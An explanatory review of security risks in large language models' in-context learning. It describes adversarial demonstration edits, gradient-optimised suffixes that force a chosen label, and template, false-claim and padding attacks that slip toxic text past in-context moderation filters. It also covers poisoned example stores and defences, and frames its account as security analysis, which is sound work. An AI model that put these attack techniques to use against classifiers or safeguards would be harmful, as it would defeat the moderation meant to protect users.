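# Security and safety risks of in-context learning in large language models

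## How in-context learning works and how it differs from fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. In-context learning is the model's ability to pick up a task from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical values it acquired in training. The material usually consists of demonstrations, or worked examples, such as a text with its label or a question with its answer. To classify a film review as positive or negative, for example, a user can put a few labelled reviews in the prompt, add the new one, and let the model supply its label. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more broadly, to include learning from reasoning traces and other information in the prompt.

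In-context learning makes models easy to adapt, but it also gives whoever controls the demonstrations a way to control the model. Small changes to the demonstrations can make a classifier give wrong answers. A long series of examples in which an assistant grants harmful requests can override the training that taught the model to refuse them.

### Formal definition and a worked example

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, give a formal definition, which He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, restate with little change. The prompt holds an instruction *I* (which is optional), *n* demonstrations and a query *x*, the new input that the model must answer. Each demonstration pairs a text with its label, and a template *s* turns the pair into a line of prompt text. Instruction and demonstrations together form the context:

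C = { I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(xₙ, yₙ) }

The query goes through the same template, but its label slot stays empty. In a classification task with a fixed set of labels *Y*, the model computes how probable each label is as the continuation of the whole prompt. The answer is the most probable one:

answer = argmax over c in Y of f( V(c) | C, s(x, empty) )

Here *f* is the language model, and *V* turns each label into a token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads and writes. Changing the demonstrations changes only the text to the right of the bar, while *f* stays the same. Researchers call each demonstration a shot, so an 8-shot prompt contains eight demonstrations.

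*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-3. The two-shot prompt labels "Subpar acting" as Negative and "Beautiful film" as Positive, then ends with the query "Amazing" and a blank for its sentiment. GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token that could fill the blank. The classifier keeps the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative", rescales them to sum to one, and returns the label with the higher probability.

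Part of that score comes from the prompt, regardless of the query. To measure this part, Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with the string "N/A", which has no sentiment. GPT-3 scored it 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative, whereas an unbiased classifier would score it 50% for each. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's score by the score that the same label received for "N/A". Suppose a real query scores 60% Positive (an invented figure). Without the correction, the answer is Positive. With it, Positive has 0.60/0.618, or about 0.97, and Negative has 0.40/0.382, or about 1.05, so the answer becomes Negative. The correction has raised the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. On their tasks, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The size of the bias depends on the prompt, so changing the examples or their order would require a different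 correction.

### Fine-tuning step by step

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights using a set of examples. An engineer first collects labelled examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the typical number as thousands to hundreds of thousands. A training program runs the examples through the model in batches and measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, the engineer saves and deploys the new weights. The prompt then needs to contain only the query.

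In-context learning supplies examples when the model is used rather than during training, and every request that relies on them must include them in the prompt. Their effect ends when they leave the prompt, because the model's weights do not change. A fine-tuned model keeps its new behaviour for every user and every request until someone retrains or replaces it. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change an in-context classifier, including an attacker with no access to training.

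*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples, using up to 32 labelled examples per task and a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). Average accuracy over six classification datasets was about 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning on the examples and 75.5% with them in the prompt. The set-up favoured prompting, because the researchers chose the examples that did best on validation data and fine-tuned for only one pass over them. At the time, fine-tuning did better when data was plentiful. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), the largest GPT-3 model, given four examples in the prompt, reached 93.9% on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, close to the 95.0% of a model fine-tuned on the full training set. On sorting questions by type, it reached 72.1%,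 compared with 97.4% for a fine-tuned model.

### Early findings on order, format and labels

Most early findings about demonstrations come from work between 2021 and 2023 on models that are now several generations old. Later studies have revised many of these findings.

In-context learning proved surprisingly sensitive to the order of the examples. Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four film-review sentences. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance with two labels. A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. For example, one order gave 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. Fine-tuning was much steadier, with results typically varying by less than 1% between runs from different starting points.

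Zhao and colleagues found a similar swing in accuracy on a small GPT-3, from 54.3% to 93.4%, and traced it to biases in the model's output. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. After three positive examples and then one negative, it labeled nearly 90% of new sentences negative. It was also more likely to predict label words that were common in its training text. Some prompt formats gave higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy under every format still depended heavily on which examples were used.

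Newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano on prompts with 8 to 28 demonstrations. Reordering a fixed set of examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points from using different examples. The early figures measure the gap between the best and worst orders, so they cannot be compared directly with these standard deviations. But Lu and colleagues also report a standard deviation, which was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on film reviews. An average over random orders also does not show accuracy under the worst order, which is the one an attacker would choose.

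*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the labels in 16-shot prompts with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The experiments covered six language models, each under two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Other properties of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the answer should be laid out.

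That finding, which would mean that an attacker gains little by corrupting labels, did not hold up in general. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, fitted a line to accuracy against the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and found a loss of about 0.31 points of accuracy for every percentage point of labels corrupted. The effect varied widely between datasets. The gap in accuracy between fully correct and fully wrong labels was as large as 80 points on one hate-speech dataset but close to zero on some others, often because the model could barely do the task.

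Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, explained how the earlier study could have missed the effect. Accuracy is a coarse measure because the probability that a model gives to the correct label drops before its top choice changes. The effect also grows with the number of demonstrations and with model size. Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations by default and only one model above 20 billion parameters. On some of their tasks, the models may have performed near chance even with correct labels, leaving little accuracy to lose. Kossen and colleagues then built a task that could not have been in any model's training data, which was to identify which of two researchers on their team had written each message in a private exchange. Llama 2 models learned the task from demonstrations alone.

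The effect of random labels also depends on how a system selects its demonstrations. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets examined when the demonstrations were similar to the query. Many deployed systems select demonstrations this way.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports an even more severe failure that occurs without random labels. Liu gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all carried the same label, then tested them on items from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 42% to zero when the number of such demonstrations rose from seven to eight. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models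 put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. All six were small base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants, so the results may not carry over to large commercial systems.

### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, which only add noise, flipped labels teach the model the opposite rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that adopted the reversed rule would score below 50%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, so it mostly followed the demonstrations over what it had learned in training. Wei and colleagues described this as an ability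 that emerges with scale. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models more resistant. The base versions fell as low as 31%, while the tuned versions stayed at chance or above. Instruction tuning does not always protect a model, however, since text-davinci-002 also comes from an instruction-tuned family.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with other model families and found the same trend with size in both base and chat versions. There is more evidence against the idea of a size threshold below which models ignore flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned some label-flipped tasks from demonstrations. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave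 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight flipped demonstrations, and its accuracy on film reviews was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% with correct ones. Krishna Kumar reasonably describes this as a failure to learn the reversed rule, since the model ended up guessing, but reducing a classifier to guessing is enough for an attacker who only wants it to stop working.

Fine-tuning teaches a model a reversed rule more reliably than prompting does. In a test that swapped "Yes" and "No", *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone performed very poorly and that methods involving fine-tuning did significantly better. Kossen and colleagues found that performance leveled off when demonstrations contradicted a model's preferences from training, and none of the additional prompting they tried fully removed this limit.

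### Why in-context learning spread

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid needing a new labelled dataset for every task. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model of its type, and it made much better use of demonstrations than smaller models. It answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with an instruction alone and 71.2% with demonstrations. Wang and colleagues link the later prominence of in-context learning to more powerful models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people could apply to specific tasks by writing a prompt.

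The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how many demonstrations a prompt can include. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples. By 2024, according to *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million. A million tokens would hold roughly 5,000 to 50,000 examples of the same length. With more demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved log-linearly on 9 of 10 datasets, meaning that each doubling of the number of demonstrations produced the same gain. Anwar and colleagues point out that longer windows strengthen in-context learning but also introduce new risks.

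In-context learning is also used in agents, which are systems where a model takes actions with software tools. He et al. describe it as increasingly vital to agents' decisions, such as which tool to use. An agent that stores records of past tasks and puts them back into its prompt also gives itself demonstrations, although nobody wrote the records for that purpose.

### Message roles and control of the prompt

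Chat models receive their prompt as a series of messages, each with a role. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual roles: the system message carries standing instructions, user messages carry requests, assistant messages hold the model's own replies, and a tool role may hold the output of a search or program. During training, the model learns to treat system text as authoritative and to produce text like that found under the assistant role. User and tool text can contain anything, including errors and harmful requests.

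The software joins the messages from all these roles into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking the boundaries, and the model reads it as a single text. The model gives more weight to the system message because it was trained to, but nothing in the input enforces that ranking. Anwar and colleagues list the lack of robust privilege levels within the input among the field's open problems. A demonstration can appear under any role, whether as part of the system message, a list the user pastes in, or an invented exchange that imitates earlier turns of the conversation.

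Three parties may control some of this text. The developer of an application writes the system message and the template, and often supplies the demonstrations, either by hand or from an example store, a collection from which the system draws them automatically. The user writes the query and can add demonstrations too. The third party is an outside source, such as the author of a web page that a tool retrieves. Security studies differ in which part the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues let the attacker alter the demonstrations but not the query, while He and colleagues let the attacker write only the text to be classified. A message's role does not always show who wrote its contents. If a developer fills an example store from a public dataset, the developer's system message may include text written by a stranger who contributed to that dataset.

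## Attacks that make a classifier give the wrong answer

An attacker might be able to write either of the two texts that an in-context learning classifier reads, the demonstrations or the query. Researchers usually study the two kinds of attack separately. An attacker who can edit the demonstrations tries to make the model mislabel ordinary users' queries. An attacker who controls only the query tries to get a particular text past the classifier, such as a toxic comment that a moderation filter would otherwise catch.

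### How studies count success

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because studies count different things. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 toxic comments. Under attack, it misses 40 of those 80 but catches 5 of the 20 it missed before, so it now catches 45.

Wang and colleagues mostly report the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones, which is 40 out of 80, or 50%. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) divides the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, which gives 35 out of 80, or 44%. He and colleagues report the drop in recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, which would be 35 percentage points. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy that remains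 under attack, here 45%. A rate that measures a drop can be negative if the attacker's changes happen to help the classifier.

### Small edits to the demonstrations

Wang and colleagues' attack, advICL, makes small changes to the texts of the demonstrations. Their labels stay the same, as do the instruction and the query. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th text, the context becomes

C(δ) = { I, s(x₁ + δ₁, y₁), …, s(xₙ + δₙ, yₙ) }

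and the attack looks for the changes that make the correct answer least probable:

minimise over δ: f( V(y) | C(δ), s(x, empty) )

subject to: similarity(xᵢ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ≥ 0.8 for every i

Here *y* is the true label of the query *x*. The attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker does not choose which one.

A separate model converts the original and the edited text into vectors, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Earlier text attacks set one similarity limit for the whole input, but a few badly garbled words hardly change the overall similarity of a long prompt with many demonstrations. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the limit to each demonstration separately. On film reviews, human annotators found 88% to 90% of the successful attacks coherent, grammatical and fluent, compared with 65%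 to 74% under a single limit.

The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time and never reconsiders earlier ones. It first ranks the words in the demonstrations by importance, estimated by deleting each word and checking how the probability of the true label changes. It then goes down the list, tries a few small spelling changes and a word substitution on each word, and keeps the change that lowers that probability most within the similarity limit. The search stops when the model's answer becomes wrong or after a maximum number of steps.

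The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or gradients, so this is a black-box attack. But the search needs the model's output probabilities, the query and its true label. A service that returns only the chosen label would not give the attacker enough information to run the search.

In one example, LLaMA-7B had to assign a footballer's biography to one of the 14 topics in DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. With clean demonstrations, the model chose "Athlete" with a probability of 89%. After the attack altered a few words in the demonstrations, it chose "Artist" with a probability of 48%. The table gives attack success rates for the same model, measured as the share of correct answers that became wrong.

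| Dataset | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots | Accuracy at 8 shots, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 59.39% | 91.33% | 97.72% | 77.8% → 1.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 41.90% | 44.01% | 56.42% | 92.2% → 40.2% |
| TREC (question types) | 41.95% | 78.43% | 90.75% | 58.4% → 5.4% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.63% | 99.66% | 100.00% | 61.8% → 0.0% |

Some of the highest attack success rates come from tasks the model could barely do. RTE has two possible answers, so an accuracy of 61.8% is not far above guessing, and it takes little to change an answer the model only slightly preferred. On SST-2, where the model was right 92.2% of the time, the attack left more than 40% of its correct answers unchanged. Weak performance does not explain all the high rates, because 77.8% accuracy on a task with 14 topics is far better than chance.

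The prompt format also strongly affected the attack's success rate. Against LLaMA-7B at 8 shots, switching to a different SST-2 template raised it from 56.42% to 87.05%. Even without an attack, the model was less accurate with that template, at 75.6%.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B (a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4), all of which were small even for 2023. They did not test ChatGPT or GPT-4, although the paper's abstract mentions both.

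### Edits that work on unseen queries

The basic version of advICL tailors its edits to one query. This limits its practical use, because someone who tampers with an application's demonstrations will rarely know what users will ask. Wang and colleagues therefore built a transferable version, which searches for a single set of edits that works on many queries.

The attacker starts with 15 queries that the model answers correctly and runs advICL on them one at a time, in random order, each time starting from the demonstrations as edited so far. After each run, the attacker keeps the new edits only if they lower the model's accuracy over all 15 queries. A further limit on the distance from the original texts stops small edits from adding up to a large one. After three passes, the attacker places the edited demonstrations in front of new queries.

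For these tests, Wang and colleagues measured success as the relative loss of accuracy. On LLaMA-7B with 8 shots, the transferable version of the attack reduced accuracy by 72.32% on DBpedia, 50.08% on TREC, 40.95% on SST-2 and 9.66% on RTE. On RTE, accuracy fell only from 63.89% to 57.72%, although the basic version had overturned every correct answer there. Edits from the basic version worked poorly on other queries. They reduced accuracy by 32.96% on DBpedia with 8 shots, and slightly raised it on SST-2 with one shot.

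This is the more realistic threat. The attacker runs the resource-intensive search once, using 15 labelled examples, and every later user gets the edited demonstrations. The attacker still needs the model's probabilities during the search and a way to insert the demonstrations into the prompt.

### Suffixes that force a chosen label

Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker more access and a more ambitious goal. Their attacker, whom they describe as a malicious publisher of the model, has its weights and gradients, which makes this a white-box attack. The attacker adds a few extra tokens, called a suffix, to the end of each demonstration's text. The goal is to make the model give one chosen label whatever the query says. With *y\** as that label, the search minimises

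−log P( y\* | I, C′, s(x, empty) )

where *C′* is the set of demonstrations with suffixes. This number gets smaller as the chosen label becomes more probable.

Gradients make the search faster than trying words one by one. For each suffix position, the gradient estimates which tokens would reduce the loss most. The algorithm draws a random sample from the most promising candidates, runs the model on them, keeps the best and repeats. The random sampling helps it avoid settling on a poor solution. For film reviews, Zhou and colleagues needed only two training queries to find the suffixes, which they tested on 1,000 others.

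The target label was "positive", so the damage appears in the accuracy on negative reviews. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these reviews fell from 86.0% to 73.4% with 2 shots, from 91.6% to 8.2% with 4, and from 81.0% to zero with 8, when the model called every review positive. Suffixes found for one set of demonstrations also worked on other sets, and suffixes from one film-review dataset worked on another.

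For comparison, they ran an attack modelled on advICL that imitates typing errors. On LLaMA-7B with 8 shots, it cut accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 8.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, released about a year and a half later, it cut accuracy on positive reviews from 97.4% to 83.6%, while accuracy on negative reviews rose slightly, to 85.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to advICL, which can use a wider range of edits than this imitation of it. Still, the results suggest that resistance to misspelled demonstrations had improved considerably while resistance to optimised suffixes had not.

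Suffixes are also harder to detect than typing errors. A common filter measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Typing errors raised the prompt's perplexity sharply, but suffixes made of ordinary words raised it only slightly.

A publisher who controls a model's weights has simpler ways to sabotage it than adding words to demonstrations. The attack seems more relevant to models with public weights, because anyone can download such a model, compute suffixes and try to plant them in an application that uses it.

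Zhou and colleagues' defence is to add clean demonstrations to the prompt, before or after the altered ones. Against the 4-shot attack on SST-2, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews from 8.2% to 41.8% when the clean demonstrations came first and to 43.8% when they came last, both less than half of the original 91.6%. On Vicuna-7B, placing them first raised accuracy from 19.0% to 69.6%, but placing them last had no effect. Onion, an older defence that removes words that look out of place, worked almost as well on Vicuna-7B (67.4%) but had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A defender who has trustworthy demonstrations would do better to use only those, so adding them makes most sense when someone else controls the original set.

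### Later tests and newer models

Yu and colleagues ran advICL against Llama-2-7B with 8 shots and found it much weaker than in the original experiments. The relative loss of accuracy was 33.64% on SST-2, 18.69% on TREC and 14.32% on RTE, whereas Wang and colleagues reported rates of 56.42%, 90.75% and 100% for LLaMA-7B. Wang and colleagues calculated their rates differently, but their accuracy figures give almost the same rates when converted into relative losses, so the calculation does not explain the gap. Part of the explanation may be that Llama-2-7B was better at some of the tasks. Without an attack, it answered 73.04% of the RTE questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for LLaMA-7B.

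The advICL edits also did not transfer between models at all, while most of the other attacks that Yu and colleagues tried on RTE still succeeded 15% to 40% of the time on another model of similar size. The advICL edits seem to exploit details of one model's probabilities. An attacker could not prepare them on a freely available model and expect them to work on a different commercial one.

Changing labels did far more damage than changing texts. Swapping the demonstrations' labels caused an average relative loss of 88.78% over six datasets, compared with 24.13% for advICL. Replacing half of the demonstration pool with unrelated material caused a loss of only 4.00%. Retrieving demonstrations similar to the query made the model somewhat more resistant to edited queries but less resistant to edited demonstrations.

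Demonstrations can do harm even when every label is right, which leaves a reviewer no wrong labels to look for. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentiment of film-review sentences, for example by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. With 32 shots on SST-2, replacing all the original demonstrations with these edited ones lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using neutral factual statements instead did only mild damage, so the problem was not simply that the model lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model takes the repeated reversals as part of the rule and applies them to ordinary sentences.

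The largest models in two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5, were almost unaffected on the same test, while their smaller versions still lost accuracy. The difference was similar on logic problems. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to 8 demonstrations and shuffled the order of the premises, but kept the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 84.6% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 and from 87.1% to 86.6% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5.

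Given these results, the 2023 figures for small edits probably do not describe today's large models. The results do not show how well these models would withstand a determined attacker, because Qiu and colleagues did not search for the edits that would hurt each model most. Zhou and colleagues did run such a search, and it defeated Llama-3.1-8B, even though typing errors had lowered that model's accuracy only moderately.

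### Do more demonstrations make a model less robust?

Wang and colleagues concluded that models become less robust as the number of demonstrations grows. In their tests, the basic attack succeeded more often with 8 demonstrations than with 1 for every model and dataset. If this held generally, developers would face a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since more demonstrations usually improve accuracy.

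However, the experiment increased both the number of demonstrations and the total amount of editing allowed. The similarity limit applies to each demonstration separately, so a prompt with eight demonstrations gives the attacker eight full editing allowances and gives the search more words to try. The success rate could therefore rise even if the model were no more sensitive to any particular edit. To isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations, an experiment would have to fix the total amount of editing, or alter one demonstration and add clean ones around it. Theorists have studied the effect of a single bad example in a simplified model that they can solve exactly.

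Even with the extra room for edits, the transferable attack's success rate rose steadily with the number of shots only on SST-2 and TREC. On RTE, it fell from 20.05% with 1 shot to 13.83% with 4 and 9.66% with 8. On DBpedia, it was about the same with 8 shots as with 1.

Zhou and colleagues also report that more demonstrations make their attack easier, but each added demonstration also adds a suffix, so their comparison has the same flaw. In one of their results, the attack was less effective with more demonstrations. When the attack forced the label "tech" on news articles, LLaMA-7B classified 20.0% of sports articles correctly with 4 shots and 56.0% with 8. For world news, accuracy rose from zero to 29.6%.

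Qiu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 32 and varied how many they edited. When they chose the positions at random, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 96.9% with 16 edited demonstrations, 94.9% with 24, 88.6% with 28 and 66.0% with all 32. A few clean demonstrations offset much of the harm, which fits the partial success of Zhou and colleagues' defence. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion, namely that longer prompts help an attacker who controls all the demonstrations, but that adding clean ones can help the defender.

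### Attacks through the query alone

A spammer or an abusive commenter usually controls only the query. ICL-Evader, an attack framework by He and colleagues, addresses this case. The attacker has no access to the model's weights and sends the model no test messages while preparing the text. This second restriction matters in practice because a burst of test messages could alert the operator and get the attacker blocked. The attacker knows what in-context classification prompts usually look like and has some harmless texts to work with.

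The experiments covered three tasks with two labels each. The attacker tried to pass off negative film reviews as positive, toxic comments as harmless, and advertisements for illicit goods or services as harmless. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B with 32 demonstrations. Its accuracy was 94.6% on sentiment, 90.4% on toxic text and 90.9% on illicit promotion.

There are three families of attack:

- A false-claim attack adds a statement to the text asserting that it belongs to the harmless class.
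- A template attack imitates the layout of the prompt, so that the harmful text looks like a demonstration and a harmless text looks like the query.
- A needle-in-a-haystack attack surrounds the harmful text with a large amount of harmless text.

The table shows how many percentage points of recall the strongest version of each attack removed. The last row gives the recall without an attack, which is the most an attack could remove. The first figure in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second for DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model.

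| Attack | Toxic text | Illicit promotion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 69.2 / 8.0 | 78.9 / 60.2 | 95.3 / 19.6 |
| Template | 88.4 / 82.2 | 95.7 / 74.8 | 95.3 / 87.9 |
| Needle in a haystack | 83.2 / 40.8 | 47.9 / 14.5 | 95.3 / 97.9 |
| Recall without an attack | 88.4 / 84.0 | 95.7 / 74.8 | 95.3 / 97.9 |

In the sentiment task, all three attacks cut the share of negative reviews that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 95.3% to zero. The abstract reports this 95.3-point drop as a success rate of 95.3%. The template attack also cut the model's recall to zero on the other two tasks.

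The figures for Llama-3.1-8B probably overstate what an attacker could do without querying the classifier. He and colleagues tried many settings for each attack against that model and reported the ones that worked best, which a real attacker would have to guess. The results for DeepSeek V3.1 are a better test because they reused the Llama settings. On toxic text, the false-claim attack removed 69.2 points from Llama-3.1-8B but 8.0 from DeepSeek V3.1, although He and colleagues describe its results on the two models as generally consistent. The template attack transferred much better, removing at least 74.8 points from DeepSeek V3.1 on every task.

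Older attacks on text classifiers did poorly under the same conditions. These attacks change individual words or characters and normally query the target many times to find out which changes work. He and colleagues instead ran them against a substitute, a version of the older language model BERT that they had fine-tuned for each task, and then gave the resulting texts to the Llama classifier. The best of the older attacks reduced recall by 8 points on toxic text, 10 on illicit promotion and 12 on sentiment, and most had almost no effect.

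In-context classifiers can still be vulnerable to such attacks. When Yu and colleagues ran three of them directly against Llama-2-7B, changing only the query, the average relative loss of accuracy was between 53.56% and 67.74%. Attacks would probably also work better with a substitute more similar to Llama than BERT is, since most of those that Yu and colleagues moved from one large language model to another of similar size kept some of their effect. Limiting and monitoring queries therefore gives an operator some protection, but it does little against the three attacks in ICL-Evader, which can be prepared without any queries.

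### The missing boundary between demonstrations and query

The template attack succeeds because the model cannot reliably detect where the developer's demonstrations end and the user's query begins. It receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer the structure from patterns such as repeated headings and line breaks, which a user can also type.

Suppose a prompt contains 32 labelled comments followed by the comment to classify. If the user's text looks like a 33rd labelled comment followed by a new, harmless one, the model may treat the harmless comment as the one to classify. It labels that comment correctly, but the software records the label as the verdict on the whole submission. This can happen even if the model judges both comments correctly.

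A classifier that is better at recognising toxic text is not necessarily safer, because the attack does not disguise the toxic comment. He and colleagues contrast language models with formal programming languages, in which strict rules determine where each part begins and ends. Language models instead rely on statistical patterns, which an attacker can imitate.

The imitation does not have to be exact. On toxic text, the attack reduced Llama-3.1-8B's recall to zero with every combination of headings and label names that He and colleagues tried, including ones that differed from those in the real prompt. It was less reliable on illicit promotion, removing 17.9% to 100% of recall depending on the wording.

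The other two attacks use the lack of a boundary in different ways. One adds a false claim to the text being classified, and the model can treat that claim as information about the right answer. The other, the needle-in-a-haystack attack, works because the model tends to judge a text by what most of it looks like, even though it should flag the text if any part is harmful. Web formatting can also hide the added text from human readers while the classifier still reads it, and this did not weaken the attack.

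### Defences against the query attacks

The most successful single defence that He and colleagues tested adds attacked texts, with their true labels, to the demonstrations. It is an in-context version of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of the attacks they expect. Attacked texts made up about 10% to 15% of the demonstrations. The table shows the points of recall lost on Llama-3.1-8B without and with the defence. In these tests, without the defence, the false-claim attack lowered recall by 62.2 points on toxic text and 95.5 on illicit promotion, compared with the 69.2 and 78.9 points given above.

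| Task | Accuracy on ordinary texts | False claim | Template | Needle in a haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 90.4% → 88.0% | 62.2 → 4.6 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 83.2 → 26.2 |
| Illicit promotion | 90.9% → 89.7% | 95.5 → 51.7 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 47.9 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 94.6% → 92.5% | 95.3 → 5.84 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → −2.57 |

The defence is worthwhile against false claims on toxic text, because it restores almost all of the lost recall while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. However, the developer has to know what the attack looks like. The defence examples and the test examples used different texts but the same families of attack, so the tests do not show how well the defence would handle an unfamiliar family.

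It had no effect on the template attack. Showing the model more examples of attacked comments does not help it decide which comment is the query.

A second defence warns the model in the prompt that the text may contain false claims, extra questions and answers, or hidden harmful statements. The warning recovered at most 8.8 points of recall against false claims. Against the needle-in-a-haystack attack, it recovered up to 39.4 points on toxic text and 28.6 on illicit promotion, though most versions recovered much less. It had no effect on the attacks on sentiment. It also failed completely against the template attack, even though the default wording describes that attack. Some versions of the warning lowered accuracy, by as much as 14.5 points on illicit promotion.

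He and colleagues also designed a defence specifically for the template attack, replacing readable headings with random strings that an outsider could not guess. On its own, this did not help at all, perhaps because the model recognises the pattern of a question followed by an answer regardless of the headings. Adding random tags around the query did not help either, and reduced accuracy on illicit promotion by 13.6 to 20 points.

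Combining all three defences did weaken the template attack, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary texts. For toxic text, recall under attack rose from zero to 93.6%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 11.6 points, which more than doubles the number of errors. For illicit promotion, recall rose to 100% and accuracy fell by 11.0 points. Another combination for toxic text lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points but left the template attack as effective as before. For sentiment, accuracy fell by only 2.52 points, but recall under the template attack recovered to just 52.8%.

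The paper's abstract describes a joint defence that mitigates all the attacks while reducing accuracy by less than 5%, but none of the combinations that He and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B reliably stopped the template attack with so small a loss. They also recommend watching for unusually long inputs and unexpected formatting, which would catch some attacks without changing the prompt, though a short template attack in plain text could still get through.

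## Poisoned example collections and hidden triggers

Attacks such as advICL assume the attacker can edit the prompt directly. In most applications an honest developer writes the prompt, so an attacker must alter it indirectly, often through the example store.

Researchers call this kind of attack data poisoning, a term borrowed from attacks on training data, but usage varies. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count only attacks on training or fine-tuning as poisoning. A developer who checks only the model will not find poison in the demonstrations.

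### How poisoned demonstrations reach an honest prompt

Poisoned examples can enter through public datasets, among other routes. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts over 100,000 datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six popular collections of worked reasoning on the site, one of which had about 76,000 downloads a month. Developers use these collections mainly for fine-tuning, but the same files could fill an example store. Checking them takes a lot of work because a single record can be thousands of tokens long.

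Developers also reuse each other's prompt templates, which sometimes include demonstrations. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people buy prompts from third-party services, which could be malicious. A buyer who tests such a prompt on ordinary inputs may find nothing wrong with it.

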